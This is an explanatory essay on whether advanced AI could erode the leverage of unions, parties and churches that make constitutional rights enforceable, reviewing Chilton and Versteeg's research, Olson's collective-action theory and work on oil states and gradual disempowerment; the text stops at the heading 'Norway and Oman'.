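# Whether Advanced AI Would Remove the Organized Groups That Make Rights Enforceable

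## Why written rights need organized defenders

Most national constitutions list rights that the government must respect, including free speech, freedom of religion and the right to join a union. The same government usually commands the police, the army and the prisons, and the text of a constitution cannot by itself stop them from violating those rights. One view in political science and law is that rights hold where organized groups, such as unions, parties and churches, can impose serious consequences on the people who order violations. These groups draw much of their strength from the need of governments and companies for people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most of this work might take that strength away, but it might also make it easier for the same groups to watch officials and organize.

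James Madison described the weakness of written rights in a letter to Thomas Jefferson on 17 October 1788, the year before he introduced the Bill of Rights in Congress. He favored a list of rights but did not expect much from it. He wrote that majorities in every state had violated such "parchment barriers", and that he had seen Virginia's bill of rights violated every time it went against popular opinion.

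Madison reasoned that under a monarchy the people together are stronger than the king, so a charter of rights can serve as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community". In a republic the majority holds both political and physical power, so a minority that it oppresses has no stronger force to call on. He made an exception for officials who usurp power against the wishes of the majority, since a bill of rights would then be useful as grounds for an appeal to the public. The argument assumes that the public, once roused, is stronger than the government, and AI could undermine that assumption.

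*Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's summary of their 2020 book, also starts from the problem that a typical government has a near-monopoly on force and can therefore ignore a constitutional limit that gets in its way. It tends to comply when citizens can punish it by protesting, voting against it, suing it or refusing to obey. Enforcing a right, in this sense, means punishing violations or threatening to, in court or outside it, severely enough that the government refrains or backs down.

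The political scientist Barry Weingast had earlier put the idea in general terms, arguing in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that limits on the state last only when they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Weingast and Sonia Mittal later extended the condition to everyone with the power to disrupt a democracy. This condition is hard to meet. According to PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they cite research that puts the life of the median democracy at sixteen years.

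### A banned demonstration

Suppose a city government announces a steep rent increase for public housing, and tenants plan a march against it. Two days before the march, the mayor bans it, citing public safety. The constitution protects peaceful assembly. Thousands of residents dislike the ban, and if enough of them marched anyway, the police could not clear the streets and the mayor would probably back down.

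The residents must agree that an act violates a right before they can respond to it together. Governments may often restrict assemblies for safety, and the mayor has cited safety here. Some residents believe the mayor. Others do not, but cannot tell how many of their neighbors share their doubts. Residents who expect lower taxes from the higher rents may be glad to see the march stopped, even though a later ban could stop a march of their own. Weingast models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens in unequal positions, and he argues that they have trouble overcoming these differences when each acts separately.

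Katerina Linos, a law professor at Berkeley, finds the word "coordination" awkward in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis* (2021), her review of Chilton and Versteeg's book. Drivers in the standard coordination game must all choose the same side of the road and don't much care which, whereas people care a great deal whose march the police break up. She also asks whether a guarantee as vague as a right to free speech can settle who is in the right the way a traffic rule does. Her objection weakens the comparison with traffic more than it weakens Weingast's argument, since his model includes unequal stakes. It does mean that somebody has to persuade people to agree.

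Even if every resident agrees that the ban is unlawful, most may still stay at home, because they also face a collective action problem: each person gains if others resist but bears a burden or risk by joining, so too few join. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The right to march, once restored, belongs to everyone, including those who took no risk for it, and one more marcher hardly changes the odds, so a self-interested person leaves the marching to others. Olson held that large groups fail in this way even when their members agree completely about the goal and the method. Size matters because each person's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. His entry on collective action in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008) explains that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of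 ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", as Elinor Ostrom recounts. Taken literally, it is too strong. The American civil rights, environmental and women's movements all kept up large organizations for years with little to offer supporters in return. Olson allowed that altruists might act for a common cause, but thought this possibility had little practical importance. Those movements suggest he underrated it. His argument works better as an account of why mass resistance is rare and hard to sustain than as a prediction that it never happens.

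People may stay home from a march because a small crowd leaves each marcher exposed to punishment, or because one more marcher is unlikely to change the outcome. In a hypothetical city, a resident values the right to march at $500 and has a one in 10,000 chance of being the marcher who changes the mayor's decision, so the expected gain from marching is five cents. The police can issue 200 fines of $200 in an afternoon. If 200 people march, each pays $200. If 20,000 march, each has a one in 100 chance of being fined, so the expected cost falls to $2, which is still more than the expected gain. The resident therefore needs to know that others will come and also needs a further reason to join them.

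### What an organization adds

Suppose the same city has a trade union with 30,000 members, many of them tenants. On the evening of the ban, its leaders declare that the mayor has violated the constitution. Members who distrust both the mayor and the organizers of the march may still trust their own union, and they know that the other members have heard the same statement. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) explains that ordinary citizens can punish wrongdoing without a central authority, by withdrawing cooperation or damaging a reputation, but only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. An institution that can spell out the standard lets them act on it together. Courts often do this, but where they are slow or judges answer to the government, a union or a church can do it for its own members.

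The union's branches then collect pledges and report the totals, so each member can see how many others have pledged. Chilton and Versteeg stress this kind of assurance, which is hard for many unconnected people to give one another. Linos notes that the two cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's research on protests that draw 3.5 percent of the population, a turnout that especially worries governments. In a country of ten million, that is 350,000 people, far more than anyone could recruit through friends.

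Money and legal personality matter before and after the march. Legal personality is the law's recognition of a group as a body that can hold property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Chilton and Versteeg, quoted by Linos, point out that a group without it has to rely on individual members to open a bank account, sign a lease or go to court, and those members may become personally liable. Such a group also has trouble replacing its leaders and cannot hide its members' names from a government that wants to retaliate. The union in the example can pay the fines of members who marched and hire a lawyer to challenge the ban, but only while the state continues to recognize it.

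Organized groups exist only if people join them. Olson argued that large organizations that last rely on compulsion or on "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. American unions became stable only after they turned from politics to bargaining with employers. Doctors had reason to join the American Medical Association for its technical journals and its help against malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product.

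Benefits of this kind keep members paying dues, but they don't explain why members march, since a member can collect them without marching. Olson provides part of the explanation when he observes that large federations made up of many small groups can also use social pressure. A member who skips a march has to face the rest of the branch afterward. A protest group that forms in response to the ban has no such branches, which may help explain why, in Chilton and Versteeg's case study of Poland, newly formed protest groups could not stop the government.

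### Organizational and individual rights

An organizational right is one that people exercise through an organization, such as the right to unionize, form parties or worship in common. An individual right, such as free expression or free movement, is one that a person can exercise alone. Chilton and Versteeg argue that organizational rights are harder to violate because each already has a defender. A union isn't founded to protect the constitution, but it can't do its job without the right to bargain. Its leaders therefore have a motive to resist losing that right, and they already have members and money to resist with. In their statistical work, including *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Chilton and Versteeg find that constitutional protection of organizational rights is associated with greater respect for those rights in practice. They generally find no such association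 for individual rights.

The two kinds of rights are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. People can pray alone, and Chilton and Versteeg claim only that believers typically practice religion with an organization. Newspapers often defend free speech, schools the right to education, and hospitals the right to health. Chilton and Versteeg still do not count these rights as organizational, because they argue that such bodies lack the membership, means or incentive to defend them in the same way. The right to demonstrate is also hard to classify. A march needs a crowd but no permanent organization, yet the crowd often comes from unions, parties and churches that exist for other purposes.

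On this theory, groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends free speech and other liberties in the United States, are at a disadvantage because defending rights is their whole purpose. People can speak without the ACLU's help, so it depends on supporters who care about rights for their own sake. Linos contrasts the regular contact and material benefits that a union or a church gives its members with the thank-you notes and address labels that an advocacy group sends its donors. Olson had made the more general point that an organization that only lobbies for a good everyone will share has no reward to withhold from those who do not pay. The ACLU can sue and publicize, but it has no workforce to call out on strike. Constitutions also name unions, parties and religious groups directly, which gives them a firmer legal footing against restrictions on their core activities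 than a human rights group has.

Churches fit this account less well than unions do. Olson wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic groups, and Linos observes that people join religious movements for belonging and purpose as well as for material advantage. If shared purpose can hold a congregation together, it can to some extent hold a human rights movement together too. Churches therefore differ from the ACLU in degree, and the difference probably depends more on how often members meet than on what they receive.

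Even a well-organized group loses to a determined enough government. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a car without stopping it. Linos adds that a delay sometimes ends a project for good. She also names two explanations that the theory leaves aside. One is that courts and police forces enforce rights themselves, and the other is that leaders who grow up with the language of rights come to believe in it. Madison hoped for something like the second when he wrote that declared rights might gradually become part of "the national sentiment". Neither explanation depends directly on unions or churches, so their decline would not necessarily remove every protection.

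### Two ways AI could matter

AI may make it less effective for groups to withhold work or obedience. A strike hurts because the employer needs the strikers, and a ruler who orders troops against a crowd needs the troops to obey. If machines replaced both the strikers and the troops, the union in the example could still declare a violation, hold mass protests and pay its lawyers, but the government would lose less by ignoring it. Membership could also shrink. As Olson noted, the unemployed share an interest but are nowhere organized to pursue it, partly because they cannot make membership a condition of employment and have no shared workplace to picket.

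AI may also make it easier to monitor governments and to organize against them. Software could compare thousands of police orders with the law, draft the challenge to the mayor's ban, or show each member how many others in the branch have promised to come. These uses would reduce the coordination problem and the need for assurance. They would do less to give people a reason to join, and would not make a government need anyone's work or obedience. It is unclear how far easier organizing could make up for lost leverage, meaning the harm a group can cause by withholding something a government or company needs.

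Both possibilities concern advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the economic, security and administrative work that people now do. As of late 2026, no AI fully meets this definition. Existing AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, write and test software, search large collections of documents, and draft reports and legal arguments. People still set the agents' goals, answer for the results, and do most of the physical work a state relies on, such as patrolling streets, guarding prisons and repairing power lines. Even rapid progress on computer tasks does not show that AI could run a tax office or a police force without human staff. Claims about unions, parties or churches under advanced AI are therefore projections from how those groups work today.

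## The evidence that organized groups protect rights

Most of the cross-country evidence that unions, parties and churches protect rights comes from a 2016 article and the book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), both by Chilton and Versteeg. They compare the rights written in constitutions with how governments behave.

The comparison uses a database that Versteeg started for her dissertation. As Chilton and Versteeg explain in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, she went through every national constitution in force in 1946, along with all later amendments and replacements, and recorded by hand when each of more than a hundred rights appeared or disappeared. For the 2016 article, they used records for 186 countries from 1946 to 2012 and selected six political rights: forming parties, unionizing, associating, practicing a religion, expressing opinions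 and moving freely.

To measure practice, they used scores from the Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) Human Rights Data Project for 1981 to 2010. CIRI's coders read annual human rights reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, then give a government 0 if it severely restricts a right, 1 if it restricts it somewhat and 2 if it largely respects it. The scale is coarse, so a government that jails ten union organizers one year and a hundred the next could score 0 both times. The scores also depend on those reports. Dyevre (2023), in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, a review of the book, asks whether researchers can trust the State Department's reports and whether reporting practices have changed over the years.

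### Comparing similar countries

Countries that protect unions in their constitutions differ in many other ways from countries that do not. They may be richer, more democratic, or have governments that are more supportive of rights in general, and any of these could explain why they treat unions better. Chilton and Versteeg tried to separate the effect of the constitutional text from a country's general support for rights.

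Chilton and Versteeg began with ideal-point estimation, which political scientists use to place legislators on a scale according to their votes. A senator who votes with the most liberal members on nearly every bill is placed near them, and her position helps predict her next vote. Chilton and Versteeg in effect treated each constitution as a voting record, in which including a right counts as a yes vote. They calculated a position for every country in every year and used it to estimate the probability that the country's constitution would protect a particular right.

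They then matched countries with similar probabilities. Suppose two countries each had an estimated 60 percent chance of protecting the right to unionize in 1995, but only one did. If that country treats unions better, a general enthusiasm for rights cannot easily explain the difference, because the other country is about equally enthusiastic. Repeating the comparison across many countries and years gives an estimate of the effect of the right itself.

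The rights to form parties and to unionize had statistically significant effects. Constitutional protection of expression and movement made no measurable difference. The estimates for association and religion were positive but did not hold up across statistical models.

The weak result for freedom of association is a problem for the theory, because that right seems at least as organizational as any other. One possible explanation is that clubs and charities all have freedom of association, but none makes it a central concern, whereas a union must defend collective bargaining to survive. The article does not test this explanation.

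In discussing another study by the same two researchers, on courts, Dyevre writes that matching relies on heroic assumptions, a point also made in the book itself. In the 2016 article, the main assumption is that countries with similar probabilities do not differ in some other way that affects how they treat unions. A strong labor movement would be such a difference, because it could win unions a place in the constitution and also make the government afraid to attack them, even if the text had no effect.

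### Before and after adoption

For the book, Chilton and Versteeg extended the records to 194 countries and through 2016. They examined eight rights, adding the prohibition of torture and the rights to education and healthcare, but left general freedom of association to other work. They also replaced matching with a design that follows countries before and after the change.

Chilton and Versteeg illustrate the design with the right to unionize. CIRI's score for workers' rights covers freedom of association at work and the right to bargain collectively. Countries with the constitutional right score slightly better than countries without it, but this again compares unlike countries. So they look at the five years before and after a country adopts the right, and find that its score improves from the year of adoption. To check whether the improvement reflects a worldwide trend, they compare each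 adopting country with countries that made no change to the same right over the same eleven years. Workers' rights gradually declined in the comparison countries while they improved in the adopting ones.

This method is called a stacked event study because it lines up adoptions from different years as though they had happened at the same time. The last step is a regression that adjusts for other influences on both adoption and practice, for lasting differences between countries, and for changes that affect all countries in a given year. After these adjustments, the association between the constitutional right and better treatment of workers remains positive and statistically significant. The book reports ten regression models of this general kind for each of the eight rights.

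Chilton and Versteeg conclude from these tests that constitutional rights to unionize, form parties and practice religion are associated with better treatment, and that respect for the five individual rights changes little after adoption. Their claim about religion is stronger than it was in 2016, when the positive estimate was fragile. It is hard to know what strengthened the result, because the design, the years and the set of countries all changed. The statistical case for religious freedom is therefore weaker than the case for unions and parties, which both designs supported.

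The contrast between the two kinds of rights is the best reason to take the findings seriously. Countries added rights fastest in the 1990s, after the cold war, when many were also becoming democracies. If democratization alone explained why unions fared better after a new constitution, free speech should have fared better too, since new democracies usually allow more of it, but Chilton and Versteeg find no such improvement.

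A small effect of the constitutional text would be hard to detect in this contrast, however, because almost every country had a constitutional right to free speech by 2010, leaving few for comparison. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Turkey's Wikipedia Ban and Popular Support for Violating Constitutional Rights*, count 186 countries with the right by then, of which only 41 placed no restrictions on free speech in practice. The gap between those figures shows how little the text achieves alone.

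### Telling people about a violation

Chilton and Versteeg also tested whether ordinary people turn against a policy once they learn it is unconstitutional. In April 2017 the Turkish government blocked Wikipedia, allegedly because the site portrayed Turkey as a sponsor of ISIS and Al-Qaeda. That September a survey firm interviewed a representative sample of 1,335 people face to face. Interviewers told a randomly chosen group that the ban clearly violated the constitution, so that the researchers could compare this group's support for the ban with that of the other respondents.

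When asked in general terms, 93 percent of respondents said that the government should not violate the constitution. Yet 47 percent of those who were told about the violation supported the ban, compared with 39 percent of those who were not. The difference is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information reduced support. Among voters for the AKP, the party of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, support was 66 percent without the information and 88 percent with it. Chilton and Versteeg suggest that these voters took the government's willingness to break the constitution as a sign that the goal must be important. The voters may equally have been irritated to hear an interviewer accuse their party, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

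In the United States, the researchers described a hypothetical terrorist threat and asked whether people would accept torture to obtain information. Telling respondents that torture would violate the Bill of Rights barely changed their answers, Dyevre reports. *Popular Support for Constitutional Rights Violations*, the book's chapter on the two experiments, describes them as tests of both opinion and willingness to mobilize. It emphasizes that opinion did not change, and Chilton and Versteeg infer that people who are not bothered by a violation are unlikely to mobilize against it. The inference is reasonable, but unchanged opinion is weak evidence about action. Someone who disliked the Wikipedia ban from the start could become more willing to protest after learning that it was illegal, without changing her opinion of the ban.

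Nobody in these experiments heard about the violation from their own union or church. The results therefore support only the half of the theory about rights with no organized defender. They don't show whether a trusted organization would have changed more minds.

The same researchers and two colleagues later ran similar experiments on restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis* (Chilton, Cope and colleagues, 2023) concludes that constitutional considerations may do little to create public pressure on governments in an emergency, though it reports weak evidence of an effect in Taiwan. These results agree with those from the Wikipedia case, even though the situations were quite different. People may have had good reasons to accept limits on movement in 2020 that they lacked in the Wikipedia case.

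### Protest groups in Poland

Chilton and Versteeg visited five countries to study what groups such as unions and churches do to protect their rights, which statistics on 194 countries cannot show. They interviewed more than a hundred people, including judges, politicians, religious leaders and union officials. *The Methods We Used to Study the Effectiveness of Constitutional Rights* lists the cases: unions in Tunisia, parties in Myanmar, religious freedom in Russia, free speech in Poland and healthcare in Colombia. Chilton and Versteeg found that Tunisian unions used the constitution strategically to protect their rights.

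Poland was the case where organized resistance failed. After the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, its government weakened the courts and restricted speech and assembly, and people formed new groups to resist. Amnesty International's *Poland* describes the largest protests, in July 2017, when thousands of people took to the streets in cities across the country to demand independent courts. Many protested for days, and protesters then faced surveillance and prosecution. President Andrzej Duda vetoed two of the three court bills that month, but parliament passed revised versions in December. In Linos's account of the case study, the new groups could not stop the government, and long-established organizations are much better at protecting rights.

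The Polish case is consistent with that lesson but cannot prove it. The Polish groups were younger than the Tunisian unions, but they also offered their supporters fewer benefits, had no workplaces to shut down, and were defending a different kind of right against a different government. Any of these differences might explain why they did worse. Dyevre finds the Polish and Colombian case studies unfocused and their relevance to the book's main argument hard to see.

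Law and Justice lost power to a coalition of opposition parties after the 2023 election. *Poland*, a briefing from the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, notes that the new government promised to restore the democratic order but still urges it to strengthen legal protection for protest. Established parties thus removed the Law and Justice government, which protest groups had not done, by winning an election that it had not prevented. The protests may have helped them win, and an account that stops in 2017 would leave this out.

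Success can also be temporary. Chilton and Versteeg chose Myanmar to study how parties defend themselves, and the army deposed the country's elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, in February 2021, less than a year after their book appeared. This is consistent with their description of rights as speed bumps. Even a victory may achieve little. In Turkey, the Constitutional Court struck down the Wikipedia ban only after more than two and a half years, apparently because it expected the European Court of Human Rights to do so first.

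### Whether rights create organizations

Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random, and critics have long doubted that statistics can make up for this. Chilton and Versteeg quote the legal scholar Holger Spamann, who argues that comparisons between countries will hardly ever be enough to show causation and that methods said to do so are likely to do more harm than good. Chilton and Versteeg accept that their regressions cannot establish causation, but they reply that the question is too important to leave alone and that several imperfect methods together can give a better answer than any one of them.

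The most serious doubt is whether the rights came before the strong organizations. In the 2016 article, Chilton and Versteeg suggest that organizational rights create organizations with the motive and the means to protect those rights. For example, a new constitution legalizes unions, workers join them, and the unions then deter the government from violating the right. But a strong union that already exists can also press for a constitutional right, and its strength can produce both the clause and the government's compliance.

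If rights worked mainly by creating unions, the treatment of workers should improve slowly after the rights were adopted, as new unions recruited members and built up funds. In the event study, it improves from the year of adoption. This fits better with organizations that were already strong, or with a new government that both changed the constitution and treated workers better. Tunisia is an example of the first explanation, since its main union federation dates from 1946 and Chilton and Versteeg studied the country under its 2014 constitution.

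An established union may still gain from a constitutional right. Chilton and Versteeg argue that such a right gives the union firmer legal footing and encourages people to invest in it. The text and the organization would then strengthen each other, and it would be hard to separate their effects statistically. If the text creates the organizations, a country whose unions have declined could hope to revive them by protecting them in law. But if the right is effective mainly because of the organizations, the same clause would have much less effect after they had gone.

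More recent work by the same researchers suggests that written rights alone can even accompany worse treatment. The constitution at the tenth percentile for number of rights contained four in 1946 and 24 in 2016. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) examined constitutions adopted between 1946 and 2018 and found that countries whose new constitutions had many rights protected them less well in practice than those whose constitutions had fewer. They also studied Russia's 1993 constitution and ran a survey experiment in Chile, which found that people see no drawback to adding rights. Long lists of rights may spread the attention of courts and citizens too thinly. Governments that do not intend to keep their promises may also make more of them, in which case the long list reflects their intentions rather than causing the worse protection.

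Linos raises another puzzle about how the book fits with Versteeg's earlier work with David Law, which identified regime type and civil conflict as critical predictors of whether a constitution is a sham. In the book, Chilton and Versteeg argue that organized groups can use constitutional rights even in autocracies without independent courts, because many modern autocrats want to appear to follow the rules. Linos finds this surprising, as do most people who know mainly rich democracies. The two findings are compatible if organizations make some difference under every type of regime, while the type of regime determines how bad conditions are to begin with.

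### Churches and schools in the pandemic

Linos wrote her review during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments everywhere were restricting rights at once. This let her test the theory by asking whether organizational rights held up better than individual ones. She compared religion with education because people pursue both in groups, often indoors. Religious freedom has organized defenders, while Chilton and Versteeg class education as an individual right.

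On health grounds, schools should have faced fewer restrictions than churches. Linos cites ample evidence that churches had contributed greatly to the spread of the virus and some evidence that schools had not. Yet in April 2020, 166 countries had closed their schools nationwide, affecting more than 1.6 billion learners, while most American states exempted religious groups from their distancing rules. Israel planned to restrict movement mainly in cities with many infections, most of which were Arab or ultra-Orthodox, but ultra-Orthodox leaders had enough political influence to make the government reverse course. Religious organizations often sued over restrictions, while parents' groups rarely did. Religious groups sometimes lost, as when the US Supreme Court refused in the first months of the pandemic to suspend limits on worship in California and Nevada.

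Linos does not claim that this confirms the theory. All the rights discussed in the book were restricted when she wrote, and she thought it too early to say which restrictions would last. Another difficulty with the comparison, which she does not dwell on, is that many parents feared infection and wanted schools closed, whereas people who sue to reopen a church have already decided to accept the risk. Some of the difference may therefore come from disagreement among parents, which a national parents' organization would not have removed.

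Her evidence about teachers is more telling. Schools might have defended their pupils' right to education, but teachers' unions often pressed for remote instruction and shorter hours, while parents wanted the opposite. The organized group prevailed over the unorganized one within the same institution, as the theory predicts. This result is also a reason for caution about the theory's appeal, because organizations defend their own members. Linos observes that when majority and minority religious groups conflict, the better organized usually wins. A church that wins an exemption during an epidemic may protect its members' right to worship while endangering its neighbors' health.

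### A larger database of compliance

*The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) provides a wider set of measures, combining what constitutions say with data on how governments act. It covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and scores compliance with 14 rules in four areas: political rights, civil rights, basic human rights, and property together with the rule of law. The ECC project, the Hamburg and Warsaw research program behind the database, contrasts Denmark and Norway, which follow their constitutions in detail, with Pakistan, Russia and Zimbabwe, which carry out only a few of their constitutions' promises.

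The database covers a far longer period than CIRI, but its categories mix organizational and individual rights, so as it stands it does not retest Chilton and Versteeg's finding. Its political rights are association, assembly and forming parties, and its civil rights include religion along with free speech, free media and free movement. A researcher could regroup the separate indicators to compare parties and religion with speech and movement. The right to unionize, which has the firmest support in the earlier work, is not among the 14.

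In 2023, Lewkowicz and Lewczuk examined whether compliance with a constitution depends on the robustness of civil society, and researchers in the field now count civil society among the conditions that bear on compliance. The 2023 study comes closer to the claim that organizations protect rights, because it looks at the organizations as well as the constitution's text. It is still difficult to tell which causes which. A government that obeys its constitution lets groups meet, raise money and recruit, so compliance can produce a strong civil society as well as result from one.

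The way civil society is measured can make the problem worse. A widely used civil society index from the Varieties of Democracy project includes government repression of civil society groups among its components. When a government stops raiding these groups' offices, the country's civil society score rises, and so does any measure of its compliance with freedom of association. The two would rise together even if the groups had done nothing to cause the change. A better test would measure the groups' membership, funds or ability to strike before the government's behavior changed.

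### Data from governments that needed people

The practice scores in the 2016 article end in 2010, before AI could do much of the work that gives organized groups their influence. The 2025 event studies, which run to 2018, and the compliance database, which runs to 2020, have the same limitation, because every government in those years still needed large numbers of people to collect taxes, staff ministries and police the streets.

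A statistical comparison can measure a factor's influence only if that factor varies between cases. A farm trial in which every field has plenty of water can show that fertilizer raises yields, but not what it does in a drought. Chilton and Versteeg can compare countries with and without a constitutional right to unionize, but they cannot compare governments that need workers with governments that need almost none, because no government of the second kind has existed.

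Governments have depended on their people to different degrees, and unions have differed in their power to disrupt an economy. The countries in the data include some of this variation, but the constitutional record shows only whether a constitution includes a right, and the CIRI score shows only how the government treats that right. Neither measures how many members a union has, how much a strike would hurt the economy, or how many soldiers a ruler needs.

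Two explanations therefore fit equally well with the better scores of countries with union rights between 1981 and 2010. A constitutional right may help unions because it lets their leaders persuade members and outsiders that the government has overstepped its limits. That help could survive automation, since people can be persuaded even if the economy doesn't need their work. Alternatively, governments may restrain themselves because a general strike would close the ports and power stations. In that case, the constitutional right would lose much of its value once machines ran them. Cases in which a government or employer came to need people less, while the organizations and the constitution stayed in place, would help distinguish the two explanations.

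## Why a government's dependence on people gives groups leverage

In a simple model, a government violates a right if it would gain more than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the product of three numbers: the chance that people agree a violation has occurred, the share of them who then act, and the amount they could withhold if all of them acted. The chance of agreement reflects how well people have solved the coordination problem, and the share who act reflects how well they have solved the collective action problem. The amount they could withhold is their leverage, which depends on how much the government needs them.

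Suppose that abolishing collective bargaining would be worth 5 percent of national output to a government and its supporters. Union members produce 20 percent of output, so if half of them strike, the country loses 10 percent. The government thinks there is a 0.8 chance that members will agree that the new law violates their rights, in which case half of them would strike. Its expected loss is therefore 8 percent, which is more than it would gain, so it leaves collective bargaining alone. Now suppose that machines can do four-fifths of the strikers' work. The same strike reduces output by only 2 percent, the expected loss falls to 1.6 percent, and the government would gain more than it loses by abolishing collective bargaining.

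Machines could change the result by doing much less than that. Once they can cover three-eighths of the struck work, the expected loss falls to 5 percent, which only equals the government's gain. Once they can cover four-fifths, the country would lose only 4 percent even if members were certain to agree and all went on strike, so better organizing would no longer be enough. In this example, software that made organizing easier could make up for lost leverage only while machines covered less than three-quarters of the work.

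The three numbers also affect one another. Workers who expect machines to do their work during a strike have less reason to give up their wages to join it. If a quarter of them strike instead of half, the expected loss falls further, to 0.8 percent. The model leaves out a good deal, including that a government does not bear the whole loss of output itself, and that a ruler who fears a strike could grow into a revolution will worry about more than its economic cost.

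### The argument that AI lowers dependence

Dependence, in the broad sense, is how much a government or company needs people's work, taxes, obedience or votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could reduce most of these needs at once. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or striking, but also because institutions cannot function without them. States have needed citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have because they are needed may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

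On this account, governments can come to depend less on people without anyone planning it. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and states adopt it to keep up with rival states. As AI produces more of the economy's output, it also generates more of the tax revenue, so a government loses less by rolling back civil liberties. Replacing workers with AI weakens strikes, and it also weakens consumer boycotts because people who lose their wages have less to spend.

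Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by asking why powerful institutions look after ordinary people. Their first reason is that people bring in taxes or profits, and their second is that people can threaten an institution's hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaced labor would remove most of the first reason and, they argue, weaken the second. They suggest a warning sign that anyone could check, which is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and their business customers. In 2022, all corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the share from AI companies and their customers approached the roughly 75 percent that oil supplies in Saudi Arabia, governments would need wage earners' taxes far less. They might still need wage earners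 to work in hospitals or the army, which revenue figures do not capture.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power and finds three main explanations. Greater equality made democracy less threatening to the rich, because poorer voters had less to gain from heavy redistribution. Rulers who needed mass armies gave the vote to the people who fought in them and paid for them, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Industrial employers also came to need educated workers. AI could weaken all three conditions by increasing inequality, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons and reducing the demand for skilled labor.

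Some of these explanations are better supported than others. Von Knebel points out that the benefits of mass education took decades to arrive and were small for any single factory owner. He also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, even though the British prime minister Earl Grey reportedly defended electoral reform as a way "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A right may also last for reasons other than those that created it. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in the early 1960s and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer needed to draft. But both governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only that a right can outlive one of its original causes.

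A government's dependence might also shift from its people to AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which a few AI companies supply much of the world's cognitive labor and could impose the equivalent of a national strike on a country by denying it access. In the model's terms, such a company would have great leverage and no collective action problem, since a few executives could make the decision. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very severe consequences.

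### Evidence from oil states

No government has yet replaced most of its workers with machines, so supporters of the argument cite oil-rich states as evidence. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it receives much of its revenue from rents, such as income from oil exports, that only a few people work to produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic. It found at least limited support for each of three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage, so the public makes fewer demands on them. They can also afford stronger security forces. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually promote democracy.

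In case studies that Ross cites, the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the traditional merchant class after oil was discovered. In Jordan, pressure for political representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell, which suggests that the effect can run in reverse. John Waterbury, however, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how the government spent their money. Heavy taxes there led to revolts, but not to pressure for democracy.

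In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) raised the more general objection that countries that rely on oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also make them less democratic. For example, a badly governed country might fail to develop other industries and so end up relying on oil. They assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between countries. They found no systematic sign of a resource curse.

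Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

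This is the better reading of the evidence, because the result holds under Haber and Menaldo's own method, which rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation. Something else that changed around 1980 might still explain it. The result is also about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, whereas much of the worry about AI is that people will lose rights they already have.

Oil held back democracy only after governments began to receive the money, and this matters for the comparison with AI. An oil field cannot move abroad, but AI companies can shift their profits to countries with low taxes, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. A country that rents its AI from foreign companies could lose the income tax that displaced workers used to pay and collect little tax from AI to replace it. Its government would then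 be short of money and might need its remaining taxpayers more. The analogy with oil fits best where a government can collect a large share of AI profits, as the United States or China might.

Oil has not had the same effect everywhere, either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbors, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratize if they had oil. One possible reason is that when oil pays for public spending, the rich have less reason to fear redistribution by poor voters. AI revenue could conceivably have the same effect in a country where the wealthy already tolerate elections.

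### Norway and Oman

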